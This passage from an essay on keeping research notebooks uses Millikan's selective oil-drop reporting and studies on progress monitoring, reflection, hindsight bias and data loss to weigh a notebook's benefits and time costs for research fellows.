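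Millikan's 1913 paper covers 58 drops. He wrote that "this is not a selected group of drops" but all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. Allchin (1992) recounts in *Flirting with Fraud* that Millikan added "no single drop being omitted" in a 1917 book.

That wasn't true. Holton (1998), in *The scientific imagination*, first published in 1978, compared the notebooks with the publications and found that Millikan had privately chosen which data to use. Franklin (1998), in *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results*, counted 175 drops between October 1911 and April 1912. Even counting only from 13 February, the date of the first drop Millikan published, he left out 49 of the 107 drops. The table follows Franklin's reconstruction of what happened to all 175.

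| What happened to the drops | Number |
|---|---|
| Measured before 13 February, when Millikan didn't yet trust the apparatus | 68 |
| Published and used for the final value of e | 23 |
| Published but not used for the final value | 35 |
| Left out without calculating e | 22 |
| Left out because they were too small for his formula to be reliable | 12 |
| Left out because he had too few measurements | 5 |
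| Left out because the apparatus wasn't working properly | 2 |
| Left out for no apparent reason | 2 |
| Left out after giving a wildly different value | 1 |
| Left out apparently because e didn't match what he expected | 5 |

Most of these exclusions look reasonable. In December 1911, for example, Millikan noted that air currents were disturbing a slow drop, and the next day he wrote that he had kept the temperature steady with a fan. It would have been odd to give the earlier measurements the same weight as the later ones. The last five drops are the problem, because he calculated e for each one and compared it with the value he expected before leaving the drop out.

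Franklin recalculated e from the notebooks to see how much the selection mattered. With the 23 drops Millikan used, he got 4.773 (in units of 10⁻¹⁰ esu, an old unit of charge). With 83 drops, including 25 that Millikan never published, he got 4.780, a difference of about 0.15%. Millikan's choices did make the result look more precise, since his figures for the 23 drops give a statistical error of 0.002, compared with the 0.004 Franklin got using all the measurements.

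This is a good defence of the number but not of how Millikan reported it. He couldn't have relied on a recalculation done decades later by someone else. Franklin himself says that leaving out drops after calculating their values wasn't justified, and that Millikan's 1913 statements seem designed to conceal the selection.

Goodstein's *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* is more sympathetic. Goodstein worked at Caltech, which Millikan once led, and felt a duty to investigate the accusations against Millikan, including fraud. He concluded that they were unreasonably harsh. The kindest reading of the 1913 sentence is that Millikan meant every drop he had measured fully. That would explain the five drops with too few measurements, but not the five that disagreed with his expectations. *Good to the last drop?* (1995) traces how later writers turned Holton's account into stories of either misconduct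 or good scientific judgement.

This argument is possible only because Millikan wrote down the drops he rejected. One drop from 16 April implied an electron charge about 0.6 times the usual value. He first marked it for publication, then wrote "Won't work" in the corner. Seventy years later, Franklin and William Fairbank Jr. found that the apparatus was unreliable for drops carrying more than about 30 units of charge, and this one carried more than 50. Millikan was right to leave it out, though he didn't know why. Caltech Archives' *Robert A. Millikan Oil Drop Experiment Notebooks* puts the pages online.

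Millikan's comments are sometimes too short to settle the matter. On 15 March he wrote "Error high will not use", which sounds as if he rejected a drop because its value was too high. Franklin thinks the "error" was instead the difference between the results of Millikan's two ways of calculating e. Allchin quotes more of the entry, in which Millikan adds that the drop is probably OK but not important. A few more words would have made clear which error he meant.

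The notebooks didn't stop Millikan from making a false statement in print, and other physicists in 1913 couldn't see them. Nor could the notebooks reveal a mistake that affected every drop. The modern value of e is about 0.6% higher than his, largely because he used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. That error was about four times as large as the shift Franklin found, and publishing everything wouldn't have removed it.

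Keeping all the data isn't enough either. Millikan's rival Felix Ehrenhaft believed he had found charges smaller than the electron's, and Holton thinks one reason is that he used all his readings. Ehrenhaft was still publishing on these "subelectrons" in the 1940s. Researchers have to throw some data out. Particle physicists now sometimes use blind analysis, fixing the rules for selecting data without seeing how they affect the result. Someone training neural networks could do something similar by writing "discard any run that crashes before step 1,000" in the notebook before looking at the accuracies.

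### Keeping track of progress

The third benefit Schulman claims is that a notebook shows researchers how they spend their time. The closest experimental evidence is about people monitoring their progress towards a goal. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 138 experiments, which had 19,951 participants in total. Each experiment randomly assigned some adults to a programme that encouraged them to monitor their progress, for example by weighing themselves or wearing a pedometer. The control groups monitored less, differently or not at all.

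On average, the programmes improved people's results by 0.40 standard deviations, so a typical person in the monitoring group did better than about 66% of the control group, compared with 50% if monitoring had no effect. The real effect may be smaller, because small studies with striking results are more likely to be published. A statistical correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues think the correction is too large because the studies varied so much. The 70 larger studies gave an estimate of 0.33.

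Writing the information down seemed to help. The effect was 0.43 in experiments where people physically recorded their progress and 0.29 where they didn't, though other differences between the two sets of experiments may explain the gap. Harkin and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to ignore information once they have recorded it. That fits Schulman's worry about half-finished projects, since a researcher can more easily forget abandoned projects if there is no list of them.

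The gap was larger between people who reported their progress to someone else (0.47) and people who monitored it privately (0.19). This modestly supports taking a log to a mentor, as Alan Cooney's fellows do. It also suggests that a private notebook may change someone's habits less than the 0.40 average implies.

The effect of monitoring also depended on what people monitored. In experiments where they tracked a behaviour, such as what they ate, the behaviour changed a lot (effect size 0.79), but outcomes such as weight did not reliably change (0.14). Tracking the outcome reliably improved the outcome (0.62) but not the behaviour. If research is similar, a fellow who logs her hours may work different hours without finishing more papers. Schulman's rule of thumb is better in this respect because it involves checking which projects led to a deliverable.

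Harkin and colleagues found no significant extra benefit in programmes that also prompted people to review their goals. This is less encouraging for Nanda's weekly review, which begins with a question about the researcher's goal. But the finding may not apply to research, because researchers often discover midway through a project that its goal was wrong in some way, which rarely happens to people trying to lower their blood pressure.

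The goals in these experiments were nearly all about health, which is very different from research. Someone with a blood pressure monitor gets a reading every day and knows roughly what it should be, but a researcher has no equivalent measure of whether an idea is worth another month of work. More monitoring can even backfire. Harkin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who used a meter to track their sun exposure spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn.

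Effects of these sizes would also make notebooks hard to test directly. Detecting an effect of 0.40 with 80% probability takes about 200 people, split evenly between two groups, and detecting an effect of 0.19 takes about 870. MATS had 120 fellows in its summer 2026 programme, so even a trial with all of them would probably be too small.

### Learning from the day's work

Schulman also finds that he fills in missing pieces of a puzzle when he rereads his entries. Di Stefano and her co-authors tested a related idea, that people learn more if they stop to think about what they have just done. The earlier version of their paper, *Learning by Thinking*, describes two laboratory experiments and a field experiment at a large outsourcing company in India.

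Education Week (2014) reported that some of the company's trainees spent 15 minutes a day for ten days reflecting on what they had learned. On the final assessment, they scored 23% better than trainees who hadn't been given time to reflect. In a laboratory experiment with brain teasers, people who reflected between two rounds did 18% better in the second. According to the researchers, reflection improves performance by making people more confident in their ability to do the task.

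This is closer to keeping a notebook than weighing oneself is, but the trainees were learning a job with a test at the end, and somebody already knew the right answers. In research, extra confidence could just as easily lead someone to spend another month on a bad idea, and Nanda warns that novices already tend to become convinced too early. The trainees also thought about the same day's work, so the experiment provides little evidence about rereading a week of old entries.

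In *Learning by Thinking* (2023), a later version of the paper, Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues find that reflection helps mostly at the start of learning, once people have enough experience to reflect on. If the same holds for research, a new fellow has more to gain from a daily entry than Schulman had in his seventh year, though probably not until she has done some work to reflect on. *Learning by Thinking* also suggests that how people reflect may matter a great deal.

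*Learning by Thinking* also warrants caution because Harvard investigated a co-author, Francesca Gino, and concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers. She denies this. *Learning by Thinking* isn't one of the four, but that doesn't establish that its data are sound. A replication by an unconnected team would be more convincing than another study by the same team.

### Remembering predictions and finding old results

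The second benefit Schulman claims is that he can recover conclusions he would otherwise forget. Researchers can also misremember their conclusions, especially about what they expected to happen. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. The students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed hadn't.

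The same thing could easily happen with an experiment. Suppose the student with the photographs gives augmentation a 40% chance of adding at least a point of accuracy. It adds two points, and a month later she remembers having been 70% sure. She would then trust her intuition about the next idea too much. If she had written down the 40%, she could check her memory against it. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect the distortion only because they had the students' original answers on paper.

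Their participants predicted political events rather than the results of their own work, and researchers may remember predictions about their own work better. The study is still a good reason to write a prediction in the log before starting a run, which also follows Nanda's advice to separate predictions from later explanations.

Old results can also disappear. Vines and colleagues (2014), in *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age*, requested the data behind 516 articles that were 2 to 22 years old. Among the authors who said what had happened to their data, the odds that the data still existed fell by 17% for each year of the article's age. For example, if the odds started at 4 to 1 (an 80% chance), they would be about 0.6 to 1 (38%) ten years later.

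The study by Vines and colleagues bears only indirectly on notebooks, because it didn't compare scientists who kept one with scientists who didn't. Pasting a table into an entry, as Schulman does, saves the main numbers if the original files are lost, but not the data needed to redo the analysis. A researcher who keeps the notebook in a company's chat channel may also lose access to it when changing jobs, so exporting a copy is worthwhile if the employer allows it.

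### What a notebook costs

Suppose a fellow spends 15 minutes a day on her log entry and an hour a week on a review. That is 2 hours and 15 minutes a week, a little under 6% of a 40-hour week, or 27 hours over a 12-week fellowship. The log saves more time than it takes if it stops her from spending a week on an experiment she has already done, but it may not if it only saves her a few reruns, as a mistakes log might have done for Boyd Kane.

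She could skip the review and spend only 15 hours. She could still search her old results, and the outsourcing experiment suggests that she might learn something from thinking over each day's work. But she would lose the chance to notice connections between days, or a habit of dropping projects, unless she reread the entries for another reason. Writing shorter entries and rereading them would probably be a better use of her time than writing thorough ones and skipping the review.

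Selective recording is harder to notice, because missing entries leave no trace. A fellow who writes up her day in the evening will remember the run that worked and may not record the four that failed. Millikan's notebooks are useful to historians because he recorded measurements as he made them, including many he never published. If he had kept only the good drops, Franklin couldn't have recalculated the results with the others included.

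Schnell (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for a Computational Biologist's Laboratory Notebook*, advises scientists to record all their scientific activities and how they produced every result. He also recommends giving each entry a date, a subject and a protocol (the method followed), and keeping a table of contents. This is practical advice from a working scientist, and he doesn't test whether following it improves research. A notebook that recorded everything would include the four failed runs, but it would also be longer and slower to write. If the fellow adds one line a day to the table of contents, she can look through 12 weeks of work on two pages and open only the entries she needs.
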